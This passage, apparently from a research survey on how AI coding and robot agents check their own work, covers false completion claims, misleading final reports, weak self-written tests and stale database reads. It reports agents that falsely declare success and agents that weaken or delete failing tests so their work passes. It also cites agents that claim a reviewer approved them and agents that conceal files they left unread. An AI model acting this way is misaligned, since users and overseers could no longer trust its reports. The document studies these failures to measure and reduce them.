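| No added check | 44 | 16 | 14 (87.5%) |
| Report failed actions | 44 | 16 | 13 (81.2%) |
| Report and retry | 40 | 20 | 15 (75.0%) |

The percentage in the last column falls from row to row, but the number of false claims hardly changes. With automatic retries, the percentage is lower because more runs failed, even though the agents made one more false claim than with no check. Only 2 of 32 automatic corrections recovered a failed grasp. Even when every grasp and placement works, the pieces can end up in the wrong arrangement. With so few runs, the differences in success could be due to chance.

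### Why the rates of checking differ so much

Luo and colleagues found that agents almost always check, while Bai and colleagues found that agents made most false claims without checking further. Both findings can be true because the studies measured different things.

The terminal study counts any check between the first complete solution and the end of the run. Suppose an agent writes a report, lists the folder to confirm that the file exists, edits the report again and finishes. This run counts as checked, although the agent never looked at the final version. It would count as unchecked if the study required a check after the last change.

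The percentages also refer to different groups of runs. The 99.53% covers all runs with a complete solution, right or wrong, while the 69.7% and 92.1% cover only false claims of completion. That smaller group excludes runs in which a robot agent looked again, noticed a problem and fixed it, so those two percentages do not show how often the robot agents checked in general.

The harness affects how much an agent must do to get an observation. In a terminal, writing a file usually prints nothing, so the agent has to run a command to learn whether its program works. The robot harness sends new images after every arm movement, so the agent may see no reason to ask for more. It may then fail because of how it reads those images, like the agents in MIRAGE-Bench that carried on after an observation showed that their action had failed.

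Checking is also easier in programming, because running a new program is a normal part of writing it and usually takes little effort. A robot uses up one of a limited number of turns each time it looks again. In the RUIBench simulation, each model reply also takes eight seconds, during which a train may move on or a traffic light may change.

The basic instructions in the Terminus-2 harness do not tell the model to test its work. Luo and colleagues conclude that the habit of testing comes largely from the models rather than from the harness. This is plausible because all ten models showed the habit, but the study used only one harness. It also provides little evidence about work with customer records or online forms, where an agent may have no test to run and has to decide for itself which record to read again.

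Even within one study, the share of failed runs that an agent claims as successes can rise while the number of false claims falls. On three of the RUIBench interfaces, Claude Code falsely declared success in 71.1% of its failed runs when it issued one action at a time, and in 86.4% when it wrote programs. But the programs failed less often, so the number of false claims fell from 27 to 19 in 90 runs. Someone using the robot would care more about the number of false claims among all runs, or how often a claim of completion is true, than about the rate among failures.

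### Agents that have to report success or failure

Agents' explicit claims about whether they succeeded can be quite accurate. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine combinations of model and harness on 25 simulated robot tasks, with three attempts at each. An agent ends an attempt by calling a tool named `done`, which has a field for whether the task succeeded. A hidden verifier separately checks the physical result. The table gives results for the three most successful combinations.

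| | GPT-6 Astra in Codex | Claude Opus 5 in the benchmark's harness | Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts, out of 75 | 55 | 37 | 34 |
| Explicit claims that were right | 68 of 72 (94%) | 50 of 63 (79%) | 42 of 54 (78%) |
| Claims of success that were right | 54 of 57 (95%) | 36 of 49 (73%) | 30 of 41 (73%) |
| Failed attempts that the agent reported as failures | 14 of 20 | 14 of 38 | 12 of 41 |
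| Failed attempts that the agent reported as successes | 3 of 20 | 13 of 38 | 11 of 41 |
| Failed attempts that ended without a claim | 3 of 20 | 11 of 38 | 18 of 41 |

GPT-6 Astra falsely claimed success in 15% of its failures on CodeActionBench, compared with 70.9% on RUIBench, although it ran in Codex both times. The tools for ending a run may explain part of the difference. In CodeActionBench, an agent that stops has to state whether it succeeded, and it is instructed to use the same tool if it cannot proceed. In RUIBench, the agent calls one tool to declare completion and another to give up, so admitting failure means abandoning the task. No experiment has isolated this effect, and the tasks, sensors and limits on each run also differ. The 15% is also uncertain because it comes from only 20 failures. If the attempts were independent, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from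 5% to 36%.

Attempts without a claim make these comparisons harder. For the three combinations in the table, every such attempt ended because the agent reached a limit on tool calls or time. Claude Sonnet 5 made no explicit claim in 70 of its 75 attempts, nearly always for the same reason. An agent stopped this way can't make a false claim, so a low rate of false claims may mean only that the agent often reached a limit.

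An agent can also complete a task without recognizing it. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulated houses, with 20 models and 1,000 tasks such as finding an object or turning on a lamp. The agents saw only a first-person view and received no message about whether an action had worked. To get credit, an agent had to bring about the right state and then end the run with a correct report.

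Two models, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B, reached the required state in about 40% of tasks. Doubao reported it correctly in most cases and got credit for 37.1% of all tasks, while InternVL often ran out of steps without making a report and got credit for only 17.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.4 had more trouble with false reports. A version of Qwen3-VL-32B that reasons before acting completed fewer tasks than the standard version (30.7% against 39.2%) but got credit for more (26.4% against 18.9%).

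Missing credit only partly measures how well an agent judges its work. An agent that always claimed success would lose no credit on tasks it completed, but many of its other reports would be false. Chen and colleagues therefore count false reports separately. They also gave the agents feedback on their actions, which helped most models complete more tasks but improved reports only for models whose reports already tended to match the state of the house. These models are older than those in RUIBench and CodeActionBench, but the results show that carrying out a task and recognizing its completion are separate skills.

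### What final reports say about the work

A user who did not watch the run often has only the agent's final report to rely on. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark called OverclaimBench to test whether these reports are accurate. They asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service or a collection of proofs, and to say how much of each set they had covered. Each set fit within the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once.

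Smyth and colleagues counted a file as covered if the agent saw at least one line that appeared in no other file. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent falsely reported a full review, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the omission. Overall, 80.4% of incomplete runs had a misleading report, ranging from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

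Each set of files contained between one and four planted defects. A reader who trusted a false claim of full coverage would have overlooked many of them:

| What happened in the run | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| The agent saw part of every file | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| It skipped files and did not mention the gap | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
| It skipped files and claimed a full review | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |
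| It skipped files and admitted it | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |

The agents that admitted a gap missed the largest share of defects, but their users knew the review was incomplete. In the other incomplete runs, the agent could have easily found the gap by listing the folder and comparing it with the files it had opened. In another 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents, helper agents that each do part of the work. Requiring them generally improved coverage, but when files still went unread, the agents did not disclose it in 83% to 100% of reports, depending on the model.

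These rates apply to demanding reviews. Smyth and colleagues chose large sets of files with scattered evidence, partly because simpler sets did not reliably produce the behaviour. They warn against applying the percentages to all agent tasks.

Reports from everyday programming contain fewer misleading claims, though how many fewer depends on what researchers count. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from SWE-chat, a public collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.24%). A claim counted only if the record contradicted it or if it went beyond what the record established, so a missing test alone was not enough.

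Some of these claims concern the checks themselves. In one case, the agent ran Biome, a tool that looks for problems in code, but kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked". The remaining line showed how many files Biome had checked and that it had applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean", but a later check found a formatting error. Yang and colleagues also studied 339 claims that agents, when challenged by a user, had admitted were wrong or unsupported. Only 6.2% misreported the result of a check. In 16.5%, the agent had treated a real edit or a limited check as proof that something worked.

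The research organization Transluce reported a much lower figure in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*. It used automated judges to check 8,600 real sessions from SWE-chat and its own internal work for overselling, which includes declaring unfinished tasks done, overstating certainty and concealing errors. The judges found severe cases in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions. In some sessions, agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work.

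The 37.24% and 1.8% figures are compatible because Yang and colleagues counted reports with any unfaithful claim, while Transluce's figure covers only severe cases of overselling. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, an agent said that a project had 14 pending tasks when it had 10, which is false but probably not severe overselling.

AI developers now also track false reports. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in the system cards for its Claude 5 models, which describe the models' abilities and safety tests. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic acknowledges that the model can pass on claims from subagents without verifying them. OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" in its GPT-5.6 card among the misaligned behaviours it found in coding sessions. These entries concern what models tell their users, not the share of errors that their checks find.

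## Checks that pass when the work is wrong

A passing test is evidence that an agent's work is right only if the test would probably have failed on wrong work. Many tests that agents write for themselves would pass either way.

### Measuring the strength of a check

The strength of a check is how much likelier a pass is for right work than for wrong work:

strength = P(pass given right) / P(pass given wrong)

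A check's strength is the factor by which a pass raises the odds that the work is correct. At a strength of 1, right and wrong work pass equally often, so a pass is no evidence that the work is correct. In the terminal agents that Luo and colleagues studied, checks had a strength of about 2.3.

The final self-tests in a recent programming benchmark were much weaker. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FeatureArc*, had ten coding agents build 73 software features in two to ten stages each. Hidden tests graded the new behaviour after every stage, but the agents never learned the results. The agents' own last test run passed in 73.8% of stages. The hidden tests passed in 50.4% of all stages and in 52.7% of those where the agent's own tests had passed. These figures give both halves of the ratio:

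- Right work that passed the agent's tests: 0.738 × 0.527 / 0.504 = 77%
- Wrong work that passed the agent's tests: 0.738 × 0.473 / 0.496 = 70%

The strength is 0.77 / 0.70, or about 1.1. If half of all the work is right, a pass raises the chance that a given piece is right from 50% to 52%.

*SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured a stronger check, using tests that coding agents wrote for 619 software issues. It ran them on 82,579 candidate fixes from many other agent runs, which the official tests had already sorted into right and wrong. On average, the tests by Claude Opus 5 accepted 66.8% of the right fixes and rejected 85.9% of the wrong ones. At most 14.1% of the wrong fixes passed, so a right fix was at least 4.7 times as likely to pass as a wrong one. With a check of that strength, a pass raises a 50% chance that a fix is right to about 83%.

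Part of the gap between 1.1 and 4.7 probably comes from who wrote the code. In FeatureArc, the agent kept editing its own code until its own tests passed. By the last run it had fixed most of the errors those tests could detect, leaving errors they could not detect. In *SWEPatchTest*, the tests ran on code that nobody had adjusted to pass them. *TDD-Agent* (2026) describes tests and code coming to agree in the same way in a system that writes both together. In most of that system's failures, the code passed the agent's tests but failed the project's.

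A check with high strength can still reject correct work. The tests written by GPT-5.6-sol had a strength of about 4.4 but accepted only half of the correct fixes, so an agent that trusted them would often try to repair code that already worked.

### How checks lose their power

If an agent misreads a task, its test often contains the same misreading. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) gives the example of a bug in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. SymPy left out brackets when printing division by a fraction, so a/(1/b) came out as a/1/b, which has a different value. The right fix corrects SymPy's rule for adding brackets. If an agent instead decides that SymPy should simplify the expression, and writes a test that expects the simplified form, the wrong fix will pass the test and the right one will fail. When one agent wrote both the fix and the test, both were wrong in 19.9% of cases, 1.87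 times the rate expected if the two kinds of error were independent.

Agents' checks can pass on wrong code even when the instructions are detailed. In FeatureArc, the agents received written acceptance criteria, and in 68.4% of stages their checks covered every one. Even so, 45% of those stages failed the hidden tests. Wang and Wu's team examined 60 stages where such checks had passed on wrong code. In each, the agents had information about the expectation that the code violated but tested for something else. The specifications stated that expectation outright in 34 cases and implied it in 12, and the existing code implied it in the other 14.

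Checking only that something exists misses wrong content, as with the files in DevicesWorld. The equivalent in code is a test that calls a function but doesn't check the result, so it fails only if the function crashes. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, counted statements that print a value and assertions, which fail if a condition is false, in test files written by five models. All five wrote more of the print statements than assertions. On the issues it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 20 prints and 5 assertions. A printed value can expose an error only if the agent reads it and knows what the value should be.

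Tests can also run against a mock, which is a simulated version of a component. For example, a test that uses a simulated mail service that accepts every message will pass even if the program has the wrong password for the real service. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, examined commits (saved sets of changes) from 2025 in 2,168 software projects. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by coding agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others. Mocks make tests fast and repeatable, and these figures don't show how many were a poor choice. Testing a copy of the code causes a similar problem. An agent may paste a function into a scratch file, fix and test it there, and leave the project's own version broken.

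Another weak test repeats the computation it is meant to check. Suppose a shop charges 7% tax on goods but not on shipping, and an agent writes a function that taxes both. Its test might read:

```python
expected = (goods + shipping) * 1.07
assert invoice_total(goods, shipping) == expected
```

For $100 of goods and $10 of shipping, the function and the test both calculate a total of $117.70. The correct total is $117.00, and using a figure from a real invoice in the test would have exposed the error.

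Some agents change the criterion until the work passes. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) describes an agent repairing failing tests. One test used `expect(value).toBe(5)`, which requires the value to equal 5. On its fourth attempt, the agent changed this to `expect(value).toBeTruthy()`, which accepts any non-zero number. In another set of tests, the agent deleted a case it could not get to pass, and the final report showed a 100% pass rate for the rest.

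Finally, an agent can see a failure and dismiss it. In FeatureArc, 367 stages ended with a failing self-test, and in 321 of them the agent called the failure unrelated or said it had existed before. Running the same test on the stage's starting code could have shown whether the failure was already there, but the agent had done this in only 23 of those 321 cases. Some of the dismissals were probably right, because 45.2% of the stages that ended on a failing test still passed the hidden tests.

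### When the agent has to make its own criterion

*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) documents several of these faults together. The study compared 66 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, and examined all 45 failed runs of one pairing, the model Kimi K3 in the openJiuwen harness, on 63 hard command-line tasks. Of these runs, 35 ended in a final report, and all 35 reports stated that the agent had verified every requirement. In three of them, the agent had noticed a discrepancy but blamed it on a defect in its own test setup, a problem it believed it had already fixed, or behaviour in the original software. The grader failed all three on the item the agent had dismissed.

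Li, Zhou and colleagues argue that the cause is structural, because the harness does not show the agent the grader's acceptance criterion. The agent has to construct its own criterion and then relies on evidence it produced itself for the final check, so any error in that criterion carries over into the result. They conclude that checking cannot substitute for giving the agent the grader's criterion.

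In one task, an agent had to design a game console chip whose simulated video output matched a reference frame pixel by pixel. The agent did not have the reference, so it wrote its own model of the console and compared the two outputs. Real repairs cut the mismatch more than a hundredfold. To remove the rest, the agent compared frame 60 of its model with frame 40 of the chip's output and got a mismatch of zero. openJiuwen then prompted the agent to check every requirement again. The agent spent seven more turns on the same comparison and reported a pixel-perfect match. The grader found 123 wrong pixels out of 61,440.

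The same model passed this task in another harness, DeepSeek Harness. It had no reference frame there either and had to construct its own comparison, but it reached zero by fixing the remaining defect. So an agent can sometimes check its work well without the official criterion. The task had stated the requirement, but the failed run lacked a sound way to test it.

The 35 reports also all come from failed runs, so they can't be used to work out how often such a report is true. They do limit its strength as evidence. At least 35 of the 45 wrong results came with a claim of full verification. Even if all 18 successful runs made the same claim, it would be at most 45/35, or about 1.3, times as likely after a success as after a failure. These figures cover one model in one harness.

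Other evidence suggests that supplying a criterion helps most when the agent can run it. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra et al., 2025) measured how many fixes passed the tests available to the system but failed others. The share was 21.8% with tests that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had generated and 5.8% with the official tests for the issue. The second figure is lower partly because those fixes had already passed part of the final grading. The FeatureArc agents had written criteria and still tested for the wrong things. The argument therefore holds best in a narrower form, that repeating a check adds little if the agent never questions what the check compares.

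### Making a check stronger

**A test that fails before the change and passes after it.** This remedy takes five steps:

1. Write a test that reproduces the reported problem.
2. Run it on the unchanged code and confirm that it fails for the reported reason, rather than because of a missing file or a typing error.
3. Make the change.
4. Run the test again and confirm that it passes.
5. Undo only the change, and confirm that the test fails again.

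Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, built a search procedure around this comparison, which they call differential verification. For each candidate fix, software runs the agent's reproduction of the bug on the patched code and on the same code with the patch reverted:

| Result on the reverted code | Result on the patched code | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | 1.0, or 1.2 if the project's tests also pass and the reproduction runs the changed lines |
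| No verdict | Passes | 0.3 |
| Passes | Passes | 0, and the search drops that location in the code |

A reproduction that passes on both versions never exercised the fault, so it gets no points. A score of 1.0 or more ends the search. This procedure solved 264 of 500 issues, compared with 234 for eight ordinary attempts per issue, and used less than half as many steps. Without comparing the two versions, the share solved fell from 52.8% to 47.4%.

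Simply asking the agent to look again did much worse. In another of their tests, the agent submitted a patch and then audited it up to three times. During each audit it could read the code, run tests and revise the patch. Between 78% and 85% of these audits changed no code. The agent solved 184 issues with the audits, while a single attempt without them solved 189 in less than a quarter of the steps.

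A weak test can still fail before the change and pass after it. For the SymPy bug, a test that only requires the output to differ from the faulty text would accept almost any change. Lu and Wang's team found a subtler case in Caddy, a web server that failed to start when its configuration listed several default addresses. GPT-5.6-sol wrote a test that failed on the faulty code and passed on the reference fix. But unlike the official tests, it ignored the order of the addresses and required an error for an empty setting. It accepted 49.1% of the right fixes and rejected 66.2% of the wrong ones, a strength of about 1.5. The issue mentioned neither behaviour, so the official tests may be too strict about the order. Official tests can also be too lenient. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes tests by a project's own developers that accept wrong patches.

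**Planted faults.** An agent can find out what a test misses by making several copies of its finished code, each with one deliberate error, and running the test on all of them. If a copy passes, the test doesn't check for that error. The agent then adds a condition that rejects that copy, confirms that the intended code still passes, and repeats the process. In the invoice example, one planted fault could remove the tax on goods and another could add tax to shipping. The agent had already made the second error itself, so that copy would look like the original program.

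An agent that plants faults in copies of its own work judges those copies against the original, so if the original is wrong, the standard is wrong too. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* reduces this risk by having the agent write a test before it may edit any code. The agent then drafts a fix, plants faults in it and strengthens the test over several rounds. This solved 69.4% of issues, 8 percentage points more than the same agent solved when it wrote a test and a fix together without these steps.

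A test's expected result should come from somewhere other than the code being tested, such as a worked example in the request, an official specification or a past invoice. Another agent can also derive it from the specification without seeing the first agent's work. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) tested this on three small web services with 46 planted faults. One agent built each service and wrote tests for it. A second agent, running the same model in a fresh context, wrote tests from the specification alone, then read the code and added more. The first agent's tests found 85.1% of the faults, and the second agent's found 95.4%. Most of the difference came from subtle interactions that the first agent had implemented correctly but never tested.

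Using a model from another company as the second agent brought no gain, with 85.1% of faults found. Sion and April compared only one pair of models, so the second model may have been worse at the job. They also could not test a shared misreading, because the builder's programs were correct in all 15 runs. Only 0.7% of the extra tests raised false alarms by contradicting the reference program, but because one bad test can block a release, they would have blocked 8 of the 15 correct programs.

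**Criteria fixed before acting.** Before its first edit, the agent can write down what must be true at the end, including the expected values and where each came from. If a check later fails, the agent may change the work freely, but it may change the criterion only if it can cite something in the request that justifies the change. Switching from "equals 5" to "is not zero" would then need a reason, and a deleted test would leave a visible gap in the list. Sion and April propose that a person approve such a list before any code exists, and that the testing agent freeze its first tests before it sees the program. In their experiment, they gave the agents the specification directly, so they did not measure the benefit of an approved list.

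### Training an agent to write stronger tests

Mohsin, Kim and colleagues also trained the model Qwen3-Coder-30B to make better repairs and write more demanding tests. They first fine-tuned it on 5,061 recorded examples from 230 issues, then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a reward. The largest part of the reward was for a correct repair. The reward also rose for each wrong repair that the model's test rejected, and fell if the test accepted a wrong repair or rejected a right one. Only a failed assertion counted as a rejection, so a test that crashed did not raise the reward. There was also no reward for simply running tests more often.

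They measured the tests at each stage on a fixed collection of right and wrong repairs. The last column follows from their figures:

| Stage of training | Right repairs that pass | Wrong repairs that pass | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.0% | 30.0% | 2.3 |
| After fine-tuning | 72.0% | 27.0% | 2.7 |
| After reinforcement learning that rewards only correct repairs | 74.0% | 22.0% | 3.4 |
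| After reinforcement learning that also rewards good tests | 80.0% | 12.6% | 6.3 |

The median test contained no assertions before training and 11 afterwards. On 270 issues not used in training, the share the model solved on its first attempt rose from 31.9% to 35.2% after fine-tuning and 43.0% after the full training. Rewarding only correct repairs brought it to 39.6%. To isolate the effect of the tests, the team kept the original model's repairs and used the trained model only to check them, which raised the share solved from 31.9% to 36.5%.

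The improvement also carried over to SWE-bench Pro, where reinforcement learning raised first-attempt success from 15.7% to 20.2%, but not to the harder DeepSWE, where the model solved none of the 113 tasks before or after training. The tests rejected 91.0% of planted faults of the kinds used in training, but only 74.0% of wrong repairs that other systems had produced naturally. They accepted 78.0% of correct alternatives, so a correct alternative was about three times as likely to pass as one of those wrong repairs (a strength of about 3).

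### Whether agent-written tests help

Chen and Peng's team found that asking agents to write more tests helped little. They ran four models on 500 programming issues with prompts that encouraged or discouraged new test files, and compared the results with runs that used the original prompt.

| Model | Change in the prompt | Issues solved | Input tokens per issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Encourage tests | 359 → 359 | +9.0% |
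| Gemini 3 Pro | Encourage tests | 371 → 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Discourage tests | 317 → 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Discourage tests | 300 → 291 | −32.9% |

None of the differences in issues solved was statistically significant. This does not show that the tests were useless, because the results for Kimi are compatible with anything from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. Agents that wrote no new test files could still run the project's existing tests or check a value with a one-line command, so the experiment measured only the value of extra test files. It used models from 2025.

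Repairing code to pass a weak test can make it worse. In Ahmed and Ganhotra's study, one bug report described an admin page in Django, a web framework, that displayed JSON data with the wrong quotation marks. The generated test checked one example from the report. The system rewrote its code until that example passed, but the new code left the field blank for data that JSON cannot represent, and the official test required the page to show that data. Of 22 fixes by Claude 3.7 Sonnet that passed a generated test only after such rewriting, 14 failed the official tests.

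*REAgent* (2026) reports that generated tests substantially improved its repairs, although at most 46% of the tests were correct. Lu and Wang's team trained a model on examples of test writing, which they selected by how well the tests separated right fixes from wrong ones. After this training, the model also repaired more issues on three benchmarks.

*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* offers a way to reconcile these results. It compared an agent's repairs with and without tests written by other systems. Tests that accepted the reference fix and rejected most wrong ones raised the share of issues solved by 8.5 percentage points. Tests that accepted both the reference fix and many wrong ones made no difference. Tests that rejected the reference fix lowered the share by 3.6 points. An agent told to write more tests writes some of each kind, so the gains and losses can largely cancel out.

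## Reads that return old data after a write

A check can compare the right field with the right value and still give the wrong answer if the service returns an old copy of the record. Large services keep several copies of their data to respond quickly and keep working if a machine fails, and a change reaches some copies later than others. A read path's visibility lag is the time between a change and its appearance in reads through that path.

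### One change in five places

Suppose the support agent looks up a customer at 11:58, leaves the profile page open, and changes the customer's email address at 12:00:00. In this example, a replica runs one second behind the primary database, the search index runs 30 seconds behind, and a cache keeps each record for five minutes.

| Where the agent reads | Just after 12:00:00 | 12:00:05 | 12:01 | 12:04 |
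|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary database | New | New | New | New |
| Replica | Old | New | New | New |
| Search index | Old | Old | New | New |
| Cache | Old | Old | Old | New |
| Browser page, not reloaded | Old | Old | Old | Old |

The primary is the copy that accepts changes, so it has the new address as soon as the write completes. Replicas are other copies that help answer reads. Many databases update them only after reporting success to the client, and the delay before a replica has the change is called replication lag.

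A search index holds the same data in a form that is quick to search, and it usually takes in changes in batches. The search engine Elasticsearch makes new changes searchable every second by default, according to its developer, Elastic, as long as the index has been searched in the last 30 seconds. Until the index is updated, a search for the new address returns no results, and a search for the old one still returns the customer.

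A cache stores the results of earlier reads and returns them until they expire. In DAX, a cache for Amazon's DynamoDB database, entries last five minutes by default, according to AWS's *DAX*. AWS's *DAX and DynamoDB consistency models* explains that if DAX does not have a record, it fetches it with a read that may return old data, then stores the result. If an agent's write bypassed the cache and the agent read the record back too soon, DAX could store the old version and keep returning it for five minutes, even if the database lagged by only one second.

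DAX caches single records separately from query results, and a write through DAX updates only the single record. In AWS's example, a client requests all revisions of a document from number 5 onwards, adds revision 20 and repeats the request. It gets the original list, without revision 20, until that list expires. DAX also caches "not found" results. If an agent looks up a customer through DAX and finds none, then creates the record with a tool that writes straight to the database, a second lookup through DAX could still return "not found".

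The browser page shows what it loaded at 11:58 until the agent reloads it or the page fetches an update.

### What a service can guarantee

Under strong consistency, every read that begins after a write completes reflects that write, whoever makes the read. Under eventual consistency, all reads will eventually return the last value if nobody makes further changes, but there is no time limit, so every "old" entry in the table is permitted. Bounded staleness limits how far reads may lag behind writes, and Microsoft's *Understand consistency models* defines that limit as a number of versions or a length of time. If the limit is a length of time, an agent can treat an old value that persists beyond it as evidence that the write failed.

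For a read-back, an agent needs read-after-write consistency, the guarantee that a read made after a completed write shows that write. Many services offer this only within a session, which is the sequence of reads and writes that one application makes. There are four classic session guarantees:

- **Read your writes:** If a read follows a write in the session, the server that answers the read already has that write.
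- **Monotonic reads:** The server that answers a read already has every write whose effects the session has seen.
- **Monotonic writes:** Every server applies the session's writes in the order in which the session made them.
- **Writes follow reads:** Every server applies a write after the earlier writes whose effects the session had seen when it made the new one.

Users of Grapevine, an early replicated mail system, sometimes changed their password and then found that the login program rejected the new one, because the program had contacted a server that had not received the change. The read-your-writes guarantee would have prevented this. Without monotonic reads, an agent could see the new email address, continue its task, and then get the old address from another replica. Without monotonic writes, an agent that saved an address with a typo and then corrected it could still end up with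 the typo, because a server might apply the two writes in reverse order.

Even with read-your-writes, the agent may not get back the value it wrote, because someone else may have changed the record since. The guarantee also applies only within a session, which matters if an agent's tools run as separate programs. Microsoft's Cosmos DB database provides session consistency by default. The client software receives a session token after each write and sends it with later reads, according to Microsoft's *Manage consistency levels in Azure Cosmos DB*. If one tool updates the customer and another reads the record through its own client, the second tool needs the first one's token to guarantee that the read includes the update.

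No system can provide read-your-writes in every circumstance. If a network failure cuts a client off from the server that has its write, the other servers must either refuse to answer or risk returning old data. *Stickiness and Client-Server Session Guarantees* concludes that the guarantee is impossible if every working server must answer every request. Keeping a client on the same server makes the guarantee much easier to provide, but only while that server is reachable.

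### Quorum reads with three replicas

Some databases have no single primary for a record. They send each write to all N replicas and report success once W of them have confirmed it. A read waits for R replicas to answer and returns the newest version among them. If R + W > N, the replicas that confirmed the write and those that answer the read must overlap, so at least one answer includes the write.

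Suppose there are three replicas, A, B and C, with W = 2, and A and B confirm the new email address. If R = 2, the answers come from A and B, A and C, or B and C, and every pair includes a replica with the new address. If R = 1, the only answer may come from C, which may still have the old address.

Bailis, Venkataraman and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilistically Bounded Staleness for Practical Partial Quorums*, give the chance that a read misses the latest write when the database picks replicas at random and the write spreads no further:

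P(old) = C(N − W, R) / C(N, R)

C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n. For three replicas with R = W = 1, the chance of reading old data is 2/3. Real replicas keep receiving the write after the database reports success, so the chance falls with time. Bailis and colleagues estimated how quickly it falls by simulating reads and writes with delays fitted to production figures from LinkedIn and Yammer, a social network for companies. The table shows the probability from the formula, the wait needed before 99.9% of reads are current, and the time within which 99.9% of Yammer's requests finish.

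| Setting, with N = 3 | P(old) if the write spreads no further | Wait, LinkedIn on hard disks | Wait, Yammer | Yammer read time | Yammer write time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R = 1, W = 1 | 2/3 | 45.5 ms | 1,364 ms | 5.6 ms | 10.8 ms |
| R = 1, W = 2 | 1/3 | 43.3 ms | 1,352 ms | 5.6 ms | 427.1 ms |
| R = 2, W = 1 | 1/3 | 13.6 ms | 202 ms | 32.6 ms | 10.7 ms |
| R = 2, W = 2 | 0 | 0 ms | 0 ms | 33.2 ms | 428.1 ms |

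The two middle settings have the same simple probability but very different waits. A single slow replica is enough to produce an old read when R = 1, while R = 2 requires both of the replicas that answer to be behind, which soon becomes rare. The last row has no old reads, but its slowest writes take about 40 times as long as with W = 1.

With R = W = 1, 89.3% of Yammer reads made immediately after a write returned current data, and a few very slow writes caused the long wait. A language model often takes a second or more to produce its next tool call, so an agent would rarely read old data because of this lag. A harness that checked automatically right after each write would do so more often. The simulations represent normal operation more than a decade ago, and replicas can fall much further behind during a failure.

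Problems can remain even when R + W > N. If W = 2 and only one replica is reachable, a write fails and the agent sees an error. The reachable replica may still keep the new address, since databases of this kind generally do not undo such a write. Later reads may then return either address, depending on which replicas answer. Simultaneous writes can also conflict. If W = 1 and R = 3, two clients can each save a different address on a different replica and both receive a success message. Setting W above N/2 ensures that any two writes share at least one replica. The quorum condition covers only the database, so a cache or search index built from it can still be out of date.

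### Which reads lag in real services

Stripe and Chargebee, two billing services, give opposite guidance on using list requests to get current data. Stripe's *Search* warns developers not to search for a charge immediately after making it, and recommends list requests when data must be current. Chargebee's *Read consistency* says that list requests may lag, and recommends checking by retrieving the single record. An agent that learned to confirm invoices by listing them in Stripe could get old data if it did the same in Chargebee.

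| Service | Reads that include a completed write | Reads that may lag | Documented lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe | Lists | Searches | Normally under a minute |
| Chargebee | Retrieving one record | Lists and exports | A short delay, with no figure |
| Amazon DynamoDB | Reads of a table with `ConsistentRead` set to true | Default reads, and all reads of global secondary indexes | Usually seconds |
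| Amazon S3 | Reading and listing files | None of these | None |

These lags can grow during outages. New customer data can then take up to an hour to become searchable, according to Stripe's *Search customers*.

A service's consistency rules can also change. Reads from Amazon's file storage service, S3, used to sometimes return old data after a write, and developers built extra software to handle this. In December 2020, AWS made all S3 reads and listings strongly consistent. A model that learned the older advice may wait unnecessarily, so it should check the current documentation if it can.

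### False alarms and missed errors

AWS's *Why doesn't my DynamoDB GetItem operation return the latest data* describes a typical false alarm, in which a write returns HTTP 200 but the next read does not find the record. Checking before a retry does not help if the check reads old data, a limitation Mansoor and colleagues acknowledge in their own method.

The Yammer figures show how much the timing of a read matters. Suppose that 2% of updates fail and leave the old value in place. Immediately after a write with R = W = 1, 10.7% of reads miss a successful update, so the chance that an old value means failure is:

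0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.107) = 16%

After 1,364 milliseconds, only 0.1% of reads miss a successful update, so the same calculation gives a 95% chance that an old value means the write failed. If the agent reads that old value immediately after the write, the cause is probably lag.

Search results can mix old and current data. Stripe's search selects payments by a cached status but returns their latest status. Suppose an agent collects a set of authorized payments and then searches for any that are still uncollected. The results may include payments whose status is already `succeeded`, so an agent that only counts the results could wrongly conclude that some collections had failed. It can avoid this mistake by reading the status of each payment.

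Old data can also hide an error, especially when the agent is checking that something has not changed. Suppose the address update accidentally deletes the customer's phone number. A replica that has not received the update still has the number, so if the agent reads from it to check that the other fields are unchanged, the check will pass. Similarly, if the agent has sent two confirmations but the search index has only the first, a search will return one result and the agent will wrongly conclude that it sent exactly one.

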